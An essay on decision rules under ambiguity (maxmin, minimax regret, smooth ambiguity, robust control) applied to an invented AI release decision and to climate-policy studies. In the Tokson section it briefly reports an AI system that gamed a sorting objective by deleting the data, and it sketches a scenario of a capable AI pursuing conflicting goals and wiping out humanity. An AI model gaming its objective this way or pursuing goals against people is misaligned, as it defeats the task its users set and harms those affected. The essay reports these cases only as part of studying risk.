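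People may also distrust the urn because somebody else filled it. Ellsberg notes that a player may well wonder whether the experimenter has rigged it. Avoiding bets against a better-informed opponent is a sound habit, but it is more relevant to deliberate misuse of an AI model, where attackers look for weaknesses, than to accidents, which involve no opponent.

### Maxmin in the release decision

For the invented release decision, take the wider of the two ranges used so far, with p between 0.0001 and 0.02:

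| Option | Value if p = 0.0001 | Value if p = 0.02 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 95 | −900 | −900 |
| Staged release | 59.5 | −40 | −40 |
| Holding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin chooses holding, whose lowest value is 0. No option in this example gets better as p rises, so every option's worst case is at the top of the range, and maxmin is the same as expected value with p set to 0.02. The choice would not change if the optimists cut their estimate to one in a billion, so people would argue only about where the top of the range should be. Maxmin would choose staged release if the top were below 0.012, and full release if it were below about 0.00089.

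The developer can use 0.02 in this way without believing it is the true probability. Hansen and Sargent treat worst-case probabilities as a tool for finding a robust decision. They recommend inspecting these probabilities, because if the decision-maker finds them absurd, the ambiguity set is probably too large.

Maxmin differs more from a pessimistic point estimate when the options have different worst cases. Suppose the experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the AI model. If attackers gain more, the values are those in the table for p = 0.02. If defenders gain more, full release is still worth 95 and staged release 59.5, but holding is now worth −60, because defenders go without a useful tool. The lowest values are then −900 for full release, −40 for staged release and −60 for holding, so maxmin chooses staged release. A developer who knew which experts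 were right would instead hold the model if attackers gained more and release it fully if defenders did. Whether maxmin favours holding therefore depends on whether holding also has a bad case.

### Rules that stop short of the worst case

Ellsberg did not recommend maxmin on its own, because it throws away whatever evidence the decision-maker has about which models are more likely. His own rule combines a best estimate with the worst case. If ρ is the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1, each option scores

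ρ × (value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest value)

Suppose the developer's best estimate gives the two values of p equal weight. Staged release is then worth 9.75 units on the best estimate and −40 at worst, so it beats holding only if ρ is above about 0.8. Full release has a negative score for any value of ρ. The rule is easy to explain, but it needs both a best estimate and a number for how much to trust it.

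**Alpha-maxmin** does without the best estimate. It builds on work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, and scores each option by its worst and best expected values:

α × (lowest value) + (1 − α) × (highest value)

Here α measures pessimism, and maxmin is the case where α is 1. A player with α below a half would choose the ambiguous bets in Ellsberg's urn, as a minority of people do. The inputs are a set of models and a value for α.

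In the release decision, full release scores 95 − 995α and staged release scores 59.5 − 99.5α. Full release is best if α is below about 0.04, staged release is best from there up to about 0.6, and holding is best above that. Because the value of each option is a straight line in p, this calculation is the same as averaging the two estimates with a weight of α on the pessimists' estimate. The evidence can't determine the developer's degree of pessimism, just as it doesn't determine how to weight the estimates.

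α is also hard to distinguish from the set of models. A developer with α at a half and p between 0.0001 and 0.02 ranks the three options exactly as a maxmin developer would if the highest p were 0.01005. An outsider who saw only these decisions could not tell whether the first developer was less pessimistic or considered a narrower range of probabilities. The rule also uses only the two extremes, so its ranking does not depend on whether most of the credible models lie near one end.

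**The smooth ambiguity model** uses all of the models. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score an option by

Σ_θ π(θ) × φ( V(a, θ) )

The decision-maker first calculates the option's expected value under each model, then applies an increasing function φ to each value and averages the results, giving each model θ a weight π(θ). If φ is a straight line, the ranking is the same as for ordinary expected utility. If φ rises more slowly at higher values, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large improvement under another.

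According to Klibanoff and colleagues, the key feature of their decision model is that it separates ambiguity from people's attitude to it. The models and their weights represent what somebody believes, and φ represents how much that person minds the disagreement between models. Two developers with the same evidence can therefore hold the same beliefs but differ in how much they mind the disagreement. In maxmin, C reflects both beliefs and attitude.

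One convenient choice of φ is exponential. It puts the score back into the original units as

−ξ × log[ Σ_θ π(θ) × e^(−V(a, θ)/ξ) ]

When ξ is very large, the formula gives close to the ordinary average, and as ξ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. Hansen and Sargent derive the same formula by penalizing departures from a reference set of weights, which is closer to robust control. With equal weights on the two values of p, staged release is worth 9.75 units on an ordinary average, 3.6 units when ξ is 200 and −2.1 units when ξ is 100. By this rule, staged release is better than holding only when ξ is above about 124.

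The rule has a larger effect when the pessimists are a small minority. Suppose they have a weight of 1 per cent, so that an ordinary average favours full release. If ξ is 200, the score for full release falls from about 85 to about −83, while staged release still scores about 58. A minor doubt can thus rule out full release without ruling out staging. Maxmin can't produce this attractive result because it doesn't take into account how much support each model has.

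However, the smooth model is the most demanding of these rules because it requires a set of models, φ, and weights on the models, which the experts dispute. One could try to estimate φ by asking people how much they would give up to know the odds in an urn, but their choices about $100 bets may be a poor guide to their attitudes toward catastrophes. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, also uses two Ellsberg-style thought experiments to question whether the model separates ambiguity from attitude toward it. The model's defenders reply that the experiments pose no such problem. Even if they are right, a government can't use the rule unless it can agree on the weights.

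**Minimax regret** needs no weights. Savage discussed it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has since promoted it for public policy. The regret of an option under a given model is how much worse it does than the best option available under that model. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest value of

max over θ in C of [ (highest V(b, θ) for any available option b) − V(a, θ) ]

If p is 0.0001, the best option is full release, worth 95 units, so staged release has a regret of 35.5 and holding has a regret of 95. If p is 0.02, the best option is holding, so full release has a regret of 900 and staged release has a regret of 40. Values of p in between do not produce a larger regret for any option, so the largest regrets are 900 for full release, 40 for staged release and 95 for holding, and staged release is best under the rule.

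Minimax regret gives a different answer from maxmin here because it counts the benefits lost by holding. It still depends on the top of the range, though less heavily. With the bottom fixed at 0.0001, it selects staged release when the top is between about 0.0017 and 0.031, whereas maxmin stops selecting staged release at 0.012. Minimax regret doesn't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn, since bets I and II have the same largest regret, and so do bets III and IV.

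The main flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also hold the AI model back and use it in a crash programme to build defences. This option is worth 80 units if p is 0.02, but loses 150 units if p is 0.0001, because most of the programme is then wasted.

| Option | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
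|---|---|---|
| Full release | 900 | 980 |
| Staged release | 40 | 120 |
| Holding | 95 | 95 |
| Crash programme | – | 245 |

Adding the crash programme switches the rule's choice from staged release to holding, even though the rule doesn't select the crash programme and nobody has learned anything about p. The new option raises the best result available at p = 0.02, so the regret from staged release increases in that case. The largest regret from holding comes from the other case and doesn't change.

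As Ellsberg noted, someone who decides by regret respects the sure-thing principle but cannot keep a single consistent ranking of options. A defender could say that the available options ought to affect the ranking, because regret is about missed opportunities. But this lets whoever draws up the list of options manipulate the result. A regulator using minimax regret would need to fix the list in advance, or at least make a developer justify each option on it.

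### Regret aversion in a climate study

Climate economists face a similar problem, because they have many models of how the climate and the economy interact and no agreed weights for them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the decision rule matters. It uses 100 model structures, built by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

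For each structure, they calculated the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare, which gave 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy under every structure, 10,000 combinations in all, and calculated how far each policy fell short of the best one for that structure. They averaged over the uncertain numbers inside each structure, because these had agreed probabilities, and applied minimax regret only to the choice between structures.

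The policy with the smallest maximum regret stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest expected welfare when all 100 structures have equal weight, which reaches that point nearly 30 years later than the minimax-regret policy.

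Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the 100 structures. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average is 2.6°C and the maximum is 5°C. These figures are averages over the uncertainty within each structure, so actual warming could be higher.

Minimising regret favours fast emissions cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret from emitting too much is about 15 times the largest from emitting too little. The worst cases mostly come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, particularly when emissions would otherwise have been high.

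But the gap of nearly 30 years probably exaggerates the effect of the decision rule. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the candidate with the lowest *average* regret, and found that it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. With equal weights, that policy must also have the highest average welfare, because average regret equals a constant (the average welfare from choosing the best policy every time) minus average welfare. So among the 100 candidates, maximizing expected welfare would lead to a policy that reaches zero in the same year as the minimax-regret policy.

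Rennels and colleagues optimized the slower policy separately instead of choosing it from the candidates, so much of the gap may come from the choice of candidates and not from aversion to regret. Among the candidates, the choice of rule matters mainly after 2050, when the minimax-regret policy starts removing carbon dioxide from the air several decades earlier.

The policies also follow a fixed path regardless of new information, which makes early mistakes look more permanent than they might be. None of the numbers carry over to AI, but the asymmetry between the two mistakes may. In the release example, releasing fully when the model is dangerous gives a regret of 900, and holding it back when it is safe gives a regret of 95. Minimax regret therefore rules out full release, but 95 is still large enough that staging ranks above holding.

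### An argument for maximin in AI regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) applies worst-case reasoning to AI. He responds to computer scientists who argued in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without being able to calculate the risks exactly, and that waiting for exact numbers would mean doing nothing about many serious threats.

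The positive argument starts from what Tokson describes as a widely held view among scholars of regulation, that precaution can be justified when a new technology has uncertain effects and a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. In those conditions, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a strategy called maximin. Tokson argues that AI meets both conditions because its future course is unclear and most AI experts see a substantial risk. Tokson concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting, and supports California's Senate Bill 1047, which proposed basic safety requirements for frontier developers, as a small first step.

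Tokson's claim that a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more is a little too strong. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question, which is a bare majority at best. These figures are still alarming, and the argument requires only a nontrivial risk.

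A more serious difficulty is that maximin, as Tokson states it, compares worst outcomes. Basic safety requirements make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome is as bad as before. In the release example, a catastrophe leaves −49,900 units after full release and −49,940 after staged release, because staging brings less benefit. A regulator comparing worst outcomes would therefore rank staged release slightly below full release, even though it is ten times safer.

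Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this by comparing the lowest *expected* values, which are −900 and −40. It suits Tokson's argument better because it counts how much regulation reduces the probability of a catastrophe. However, it needs a set of credible probabilities, and with p as high as 0.02 it favours holding the AI model back, which goes well beyond basic safety requirements.

Tokson does not apply maximin strictly, and accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits of the innovation it would impede are likely to exceed the harms from AI. This is close to an ordinary cost-benefit comparison with rough numbers. The concession is sensible, particularly since precautions can themselves cause harm, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected. But once a regulator compares likely benefits with likely harms, the worst case no longer determines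 the decision.

Tokson also rejects the claim that extinction risk cannot be estimated. He divides the scenario into steps, each with some precedent, and suggests multiplying their probabilities. Developers might build AI that is generally more capable than people, as they already have for chess and Go. The AI might pursue goals that conflict with ours, as when a system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data because that was quicker. It might then wipe us out, as humans have wiped out other species. Species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

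These precedents make the estimates less arbitrary, but the range is still wide. If each of the three steps has a probability between 10 and 50 per cent, given the steps before it, the probability of all three is between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent. A regulator using maxmin would act on the 12.5 per cent, which assumes the most pessimistic figure at every step.

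## Robust control: guarding against errors in a reference model

Maxmin treats every model in the ambiguity set equally, however implausible, and ignores every model outside it. Under robust control, a decision-maker starts from one reference model and takes other models less seriously the more they differ from it. The developer in the release example could keep p = 0.0005 as its reference model and still allow for errors that nobody has identified.

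### From engineering to economics

Control engineers design rules for steering a system, such as an autopilot that adjusts an aircraft's rudder as conditions change. They choose a rule by working out how it would perform in a model of the system and its disturbances. Engineers commonly assumed that each disturbance was independent of the last and that disturbances followed a bell curve with an average of zero. But gusts of wind can push an aircraft the same way for minutes at a time, so the rule that works best in the model may work badly in flight. Hansen and Sargent describe robust control based on relative entropy as a response to these oversimplified assumptions. Jacobson published an early version in 1973, and Whittle, Petersen and other control theorists later developed the idea.

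Economic policymakers have much the same problem. A central bank sets interest rates using a model of the economy that it knows is simplified, and it can't list all the ways the model may be wrong. Hansen and Sargent began adapting the engineers' methods to economics in 1995, and by 2001 they had a general rule for making decisions when the model is in doubt.

### A game against an imagined opponent

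The rule works like a game. The decision-maker picks an option, and an imagined opponent then changes the reference model's probabilities to make that option do as badly as possible. The decision-maker foresees this and picks the option that holds up best. An opponent with a free hand would put all the probability on the worst outcome, and the reference model would then be useless. Hansen and Sargent therefore restrain the opponent with relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones:

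R(m‖q) = Σ_x m(x) × log[ m(x) / q(x) ]

Here q(x) is the reference model's probability of outcome x under the chosen option, and m(x) is the probability the opponent puts in its place. Relative entropy is zero if the two are equal for every outcome, and it grows as they diverge. Raising the probability of a catastrophe from 0.05 per cent to 0.6 per cent requires a relative entropy of just under 0.01, and raising it to 92 per cent requires about 6.7. If the reference model assigns an outcome zero probability, the opponent can't assign it a positive one, because that would make relative entropy infinite.

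There are two ways to impose the restraint. In the constraint form, the opponent has a fixed allowance η, and the decision-maker scores option a by

min over m with R(m‖q) ≤ η of Σ_x m(x) × u(a, x)

In the multiplier form, the opponent can go as far as it likes but pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy:

min over m of [ Σ_x m(x) × u(a, x) + θ × R(m‖q) ]

Here θ is a number, unrelated to the θ that labelled a probability model in earlier formulas. When θ is very high, the penalty on distortion is so large that the score is close to ordinary expected utility. As θ falls towards zero, the score approaches the worst outcome that the reference model allows.

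The constraint form is a special case of maxmin, in which the ambiguity set contains every model within a certain distance of the reference model. Economists mostly use the multiplier form because it is easier to solve, as Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes. The opponent's best move in that form is

m*(x) = q(x) × e^(−u(a, x)/θ) / Σ_y q(y) × e^(−u(a, y)/θ)

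This is called exponential tilting. The opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with how bad the outcome is, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting m* into the multiplier form gives the option's score:

−θ × log[ Σ_x q(x) × e^(−u(a, x)/θ) ]

The smooth ambiguity model produced the same formula, with ξ in place of θ, but there the decision-maker doubted the weights on rival models. She first averaged over outcomes within each model, so the worst number in the formula was an expected value of −900. Here she doubts the outcome probabilities themselves, and the full loss of 50,000 units goes into the exponent.

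### The release decision with a distorted reference model

The reference model here is p = 0.0005, a 0.05 per cent probability of catastrophe under full release. A catastrophe leaves the developer 50,000 units worse off, so tilting multiplies the odds of one by e^(50,000/θ). With θ at 20,000, that factor is e^2.5, or about 12, which raises the probability to about 0.6 per cent. With θ at 5,000, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the probability becomes 92 per cent.

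| θ | Tilted probability, full release | Score, full release | Tilted probability, staged release | Score, staged release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.05% | 75 | 0.005% | 57.5 | Full release |
| 20,000 | 0.61% | −11.5 | 0.061% | 48.8 | Staged release |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | −611 | 0.74% | −13.4 | Holding |
| 5,000 | 92% | −12,330 | 52% | −3,653 | Holding |

Holding always scores 0 because, in this example, it carries no chance of catastrophe for the opponent to increase. At θ = 20,000, the opponent's distortion lowers the expected value of full release from 75 to about −203, but incurs a penalty of 20,000 × 0.0096, or about 191 units. Adding the penalty back gives full release a score of −11.5.

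Full release is best when θ is above about 47,000, staged release is best between about 10,500 and 47,000, and holding is best below about 10,500. Under full release, halving θ from 20,000 to 10,000 multiplies the tilted probability of a catastrophe by 11, and halving θ again raises that probability above one half.

The reference probability p, which experts argue about, has much less influence on the decision than θ. With θ at 5,000, the developer would have to cut p about ninetyfold, to one chance in 180,000, before staged release scored better than holding. Raising θ to a little over 10,500 has the same effect. When losses are catastrophic, a developer can therefore reverse the decision by roughly doubling θ, which no test of the AI model can measure.

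θ also has no meaning apart from the payoffs. Strzalecki proves that rescaling the units of utility requires rescaling θ by the same factor, so a developer can't borrow a value from a study of something else. A change in the estimated loss matters as well. If a catastrophe costs 100,000 units and θ stays at 20,000, the tilted probability under full release is 6.9 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, and holding becomes the best option.

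Strzalecki suggests measuring θ with Ellsberg's two urns, by seeing how much people will give up to bet on the one with known contents. The results would be hard to use here. Suppose a bet pays 100 units and a developer would accept a known 49 per cent chance of winning in place of an unknown chance that it estimates at 50 per cent. That mild preference implies a θ of about 1,250, which in the release decision would lead the developer to treat a catastrophe under full release as practically certain. A developer with a θ of 20,000 would give up only about a sixteenth of a unit in the urn bet, which an experimenter might never notice.

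The two forms of the rule can also disagree. With an allowance η of 0.001, the opponent can raise the probability of catastrophe to about 0.18 per cent under full release and 0.062 per cent under staged release. Full release is then worth 10 units, staged release 29 and holding 0, so the developer chooses staged release. If η rises to 0.0096, the relative entropy that the opponent uses against full release when θ is 20,000, the value of full release falls to −203 and that of staged release to −93. The developer then holds, although the multiplier form chose staged release.

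This happens because an opponent with a fixed limit on distortion uses all of it against every option. An opponent who instead faces a penalty for distortion uses only a tenth as much against staged release, where a catastrophe is less likely to begin with. For any one option, some penalty θ has the same effect as a given limit η, but the matching θ differs between options. A regulator writing one of these rules would therefore have to specify whether it uses a limit or a penalty, as well as the number.

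### Who would choose this way?

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini identified a broader family of rules in 2006, and Strzalecki restates their conditions. These differ from Gilboa and Schmeidler's mainly in using a weaker form of certainty independence. The original form requires that mixing two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. The weaker form requires only that the ranking of the mixtures stays the same when another sure prize replaces the first in that proportion, so changing the proportion can change the ranking.

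Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number can change the choice under robust control, but not under maxmin. If every payoff in the release example were a hundredth as large, a developer with θ at 5,000 would choose full release instead of holding, because the factor multiplying the odds of catastrophe would be only 1.1.

People who meet these conditions have what economists call variational preferences. They score each option by its lowest value of

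Σ_x m(x) × u(a, x) + c(m)

where c(m) is the cost of using model m. Setting the cost at zero inside a set of models and infinity outside it gives maxmin, and setting it at θ × R(m‖q) gives the multiplier form. An infinite cost for every model but one leaves ordinary expected utility. The conditions don't say which cost function to use.

Strzalecki proves that if a person with variational preferences also obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, then under some technical conditions the cost must be relative entropy multiplied by some θ, which is the multiplier form. People break this principle in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, but multiplier preferences can still account for the usual choice in his two-urn version. There the opponent can distort the probabilities for the unknown urn but not the known one, so a person with multiplier preferences will prefer to bet on the known urn, as most people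 do.

The proof also shows that someone who fully trusts the reference model but has a stronger dislike of large losses can make exactly the same choices as someone who uses the multiplier form. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see choices between bets with known and unknown odds. The observer could not tell from a developer's release decisions alone whether it distrusted its safety estimates or trusted them and was very afraid of a catastrophe.

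### Doubting every model at once

Optimists and pessimists each have their own model, so a single reference model fits their dispute poorly. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2025) separates the choice between rival models from the possibility that all of them are wrong. It calls models that rest on scientific theory or evidence "structured". All other probability distributions are "unstructured", and the decision-maker uses them only to explore how the structured models might fail.

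Let Q be the set of structured models. In the version based on relative entropy, the decision-maker scores each option by

min over q in Q of { min over m of [ Σ_x m(x) × u(a, x) + θ × R(m‖q) ] }

The inner minimum distorts one structured model, as in the multiplier form, and the outer minimum selects the structured model with the worst result. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the structured ones. With only one structured model, the rule reduces to the multiplier form. If θ is infinite, there is no belt and the rule becomes maxmin over Q. By their definition, someone who uses plain maxmin dislikes ambiguity but isn't worried about misspecification. If every structured model gives one option a higher expected value than another, that person will prefer it.

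A small change to the release example shows why this matters. Suppose the optimists put p at 0.0005 and the pessimists put it at 0.005. Staged release is worth 57.5 units in the optimists' model and 35 in the pessimists', so both prefer it to holding. Maxmin also chooses staged release, because full release is worth −150 in the pessimists' model. If we add a belt with θ at 20,000, staged release is still worth 48.8 with the optimists' model but −51.5 with the pessimists', so the developer holds. The developer chooses staged release only if θ is above about 32,000.

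The developer thus rejects an option that both groups of experts prefer to holding. Rejecting it may be reasonable if both groups based their estimates on the same flawed safety tests, because their agreement is then weak evidence. But θ then has to represent how flawed the tests might be, and the developer can't get that number from the experts' models.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues justify the rule by giving the decision-maker two rankings. The first is a considered judgement, which may leave some options unranked. It places one option above another only if that option scores at least as well with every structured model, belt included. The second governs actual choices, so it must be complete. It follows the considered judgement where there is one and otherwise favours an option with a certain result over an uncertain one. In the example, staging beats full release with both models, but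 neither staging nor holding beats the other with both, so the developer holds because the result is certain. This default is a matter of temperament, and a bolder developer could stage the release instead.

The structured models still matter when the belt is added. In the relative-entropy version, if all of them agree that one event is at least as likely as another, the decision-maker will still bet on the first event if the prizes are the same. Hansen and Sargent also describe a variant in which the opponent faces one penalty for changing the weights on the models and another for distorting the models themselves. Using a single penalty for both simplifies the calculations, but they find it too restrictive for many problems.

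### A full application to climate policy

Nobody appears to have applied robust control with relative entropy to the release of an AI model. The policy applications listed on Lars Peter Hansen's website cover climate change, a pandemic and tropical forests, but not AI. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, an April 2026 working paper by Barnett, Brock and colleagues, is one of the most developed of these applications. It concerns a planner who must act before knowing how much harm severe warming would do, while hoping for a technology that would solve the problem.

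The planner decides how much carbon to emit, how much to invest in ordinary capital and how much to spend on clean energy research. The planner starts with equal weights on 144 climate models and on 20 damage curves. If warming continues, the planner learns which damage curve is correct at some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C. Research may also produce a breakthrough that ends emissions, and more research makes this likely to happen sooner.

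An opponent can then distort the growth of the economy, the chances of both events, and the weights on the damage curves and climate models. Barnett and colleagues apply one penalty to changes in the weights on the climate models and another to the other distortions. They solve the problem with the second penalty set to infinity (no distortion), 0.1 and 0.05, and adjust the first to match. Both penalties are in units of the planner's utility, so they can't be compared with θ in the release example.

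| | No distortion | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy research, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Tilted chance that the breakthrough comes before news about damage | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Tilted average warming per trillion tonnes of carbon | 1.86°C | 1.89°C | 1.95°C |

Doubt about the model makes the planner spend up to five times as much on research, but cuts initial emissions by only 9 per cent. Uncertainty about the technology alone produces more than half of each change. At the lower price, research is 2.23 per cent of output if the opponent can distort only the technology, compared with 0.64 per cent if it can distort only the climate models, which is almost the same as with no distortion. This is because the opponent hardly tilts the probabilities of the climate models but makes an early breakthrough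 much less likely.

In the model, a planner who fears that research will take longer has a reason to spend less on it. But a breakthrough would also remove a major source of uncertainty, which is worth more to a planner who worries about uncertainty, and this second effect is stronger at the prices in the table. Barnett and colleagues found that the pattern eventually reverses in a simpler version where only the breakthrough is uncertain. Research spending rises from 0.75 to 2.88 per cent of output as the price falls from infinity to 0.01 and the planner becomes more cautious. It then drops to 1.55 per cent at a price of 0.007, because the planner becomes too pessimistic about success.

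Doubt also leads the planner to spend earlier on research. With no distortion, median research spending is 1.57 per cent of output just before the planner learns about the damage curve and 2.21 per cent just after. With a distortion penalty of 0.05, it is 5.91 per cent before and 5.40 per cent after.

The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Barnett and colleagues present them as illustrations and say that researchers should not choose society's aversion to uncertainty. For some of the results, they note, penalty parameters of 0.1 and 0.05 are equivalent to fully trusting the model with risk-aversion parameters of 11 and 21. The roughly comparable parameter in Jones's calculations for AI, γ, ran from about 1 to 3. A reader who finds 21 implausibly high has reason to discount the most dramatic column of the table. The qualitative result is more useful. Distrust of a model can favour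 investing in a way out of the danger over simply doing less.

### Absurd implied beliefs

Robust control can also produce extreme recommendations from assumptions that are not obvious. *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) argued that economists were mistaking a shortcut for an improvement on expected utility. A minimax procedure implicitly assigns probabilities that the decision-maker might firmly reject on seeing them. Sims thought a shortcut might be good enough for someone buying a washing machine, but that a central bank should meet a much stricter standard.

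Sims also objected that such rules break the sure-thing principle, and that applying them separately to each choice in a series can expose someone to a Dutch book. This objection applies to maxmin and the constraint form, but has less force against the multiplier form, which Strzalecki later proved obeys the principle. The complaint about hidden probabilities applies to both forms. In the release example, "θ = 5,000" looks like a harmless technical setting, but it corresponds to a probability of 92 per cent, far above the 2 per cent that even the pessimists defend.

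The usual reply is to inspect the worst-case probabilities, as Hansen and Sargent advise. This advice goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Hansen (2026) recommends trying several values of the penalty and inspecting the worst-case distribution for each in his August lecture slides, *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*. Sims would accept much of this. He suggested that minimax results can usefully prompt people to examine their assumptions, as long as they discard any that make no sense.

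*Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) reports this kind of inspection for four models used at the European Central Bank. Kuester and Wieland found that a minimax policy gave up only a moderate amount of expected performance. They also found that the weights on the four models that would lead an expected-utility maximizer to choose the same policy leaned strongly towards one model. Someone who considered that model unlikely would have a good reason to reject the policy, despite the moderate loss in expected performance.

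Worst-case probabilities are harder to inspect when there are only a few distinct options. If a policymaker can adjust a policy smoothly, as with an interest rate, then under fairly general conditions the robust policy is also the best one for someone who believes the worst-case probabilities. In the release decision, however, each option has its own worst case. A developer that holds at θ = 5,000 has to inspect the worst cases of the options it rejected, because holding leaves the opponent nothing to distort.

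Holding the AI model back can still be the right decision even if the 92 per cent probability is absurd, because anyone who puts p above 0.012 would do the same. The 92 per cent does show that the reference estimate has almost no influence at this θ. If the developer caps the tilted probability under full release at the pessimists' 2 per cent, θ must be at least about 13,500, and staged release is best from there up to 47,000. Maxmin with the same 2 per cent limit led to holding, because it had no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

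Inspection therefore helps, but someone still has to judge which probabilities are absurd. That is easier than agreeing on a single estimate, since people who disagree about whether p is 0.0005 or 0.02 can agree that it is not 0.92. Inspection would help less in choosing between values of θ that imply probabilities of 1 per cent and 3 per cent.

Sims also complained that the monetary policy studies under discussion let the opponent distort a model's coefficients, but took for granted that policymakers knew whether inflation affects output in the long run, and ignored the danger of a deflationary spiral. He considered those questions far more important. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues themselves quote the statistician George Box's warning that "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

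The release example similarly assumes that holding the model carries no risk. Suppose that a model held in-house has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because thieves steal the weights. In an ordinary calculation, this lowers the value of holding by only half a unit. But with θ at 10,000, the score for holding falls to −14.7, just below the −13.4 for staged release, so the developer should release the model in stages.

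## Choosing which probability models to take seriously

Every robust rule needs a set of probability models, and the theorems behind the rules don't determine which models belong in it. In the release decision, the choice of models usually matters more than the choice of rule. Staged release has the highest expected value at every p between about 0.00089 and 0.012. If p is in that range under every credible model, maxmin, alpha-maxmin, minimax regret, the smooth model and a plain average all choose staged release, whatever weights or degree of pessimism the developer uses. These rules can disagree only when the models give values of p on both sides of one of those limits.

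The set is also easier to manipulate than the rule. A developer using maxmin switches from holding to staged release if it cuts the top of its range from 0.013 to 0.011. It can therefore announce a cautious rule and still get the decision it wants by leaving out one inconvenient model. Opponents of a release can get the opposite decision by adding one. A developer could build the set from expert forecasts, a relative-entropy ball, detection-error probabilities, test data or causal scenarios. These methods differ mainly in what determines the size of the set.

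### Expert forecasts

The simplest procedure is to ask a panel for estimates of p and keep every value between the lowest and the highest. The width of this range depends on who is on the panel and how large it is, because an extra member can widen the range but never narrow it. Suppose one qualified expert in 20 would put p above 0.012. A random panel of 10 has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such expert, and a panel of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. A developer using maxmin would therefore be more likely to hold its AI model back because it had consulted more people. Dropping the most extreme answers helps, but somebody has to decide how many to drop.

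The range also measures only disagreement, so it misses any error the experts share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It points out that experts struggle to give informed judgements without test results or real incidents to calibrate on. Few people understand both AI and the relevant field of harm, such as biology.

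Some workshop participants were interested in using language models to simulate experts, which would be much cheaper than consulting real ones. But the answers depend on the prompt and would come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed. A developer could also generate as many opinions as it liked, a serious drawback when one extreme opinion can set the top of the range.

### A relative-entropy ball

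A developer with one reference probability model can include every distribution within a relative entropy of η from it, as in the constraint form of robust control, so η alone determines the size of the set. With p = 0.0005 as the reference, full release is best if η is below about 0.00025, staged release is best between about 0.00025 and 0.0027, and holding is best above that. The developer could not determine whether 0.0027 is too large by measuring the AI model.

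Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, suggest some ways to deal with the choice of η, the size of the ball. One is to plot each option's best and worst expected loss as the ball grows, and look for the point where another option could overtake the preferred one. The developer can then judge whether that point seems close or remote, without choosing η in advance. Another is to represent the reference model by many simulated cases and see how the worst-case distribution reweights them. If nearly all the weight moves to a handful of terrible cases, the ball is probably too large.

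A less obvious flaw is that the ball ignores what people know about how the options are related. At η = 0.0027, the worst case in the ball raises the probability of catastrophe about sixfold under full release, to 0.0029, and 24-fold under staged release, to 0.0012. Staging then cuts the probability by only about 60 per cent instead of 90, although nobody has given a reason to doubt that vetting and monitoring work. A ball is a reasonable way to allow for unspecified errors, but it may include models that no expert would defend.

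### Detection-error probabilities

Economists have found a way to tie the size of the set to data. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose guarding against models that would be hard to tell apart from the reference model with the data available. The procedure starts with the worst-case model that robust control produces for some penalty θ. The analyst then imagines a statistician who sees a record of data and has to guess which of the two models produced it. The detection-error probability is

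½ × Pr(guess the worst case, if the reference model is true) + ½ × Pr(guess the reference model, if the worst case is true)

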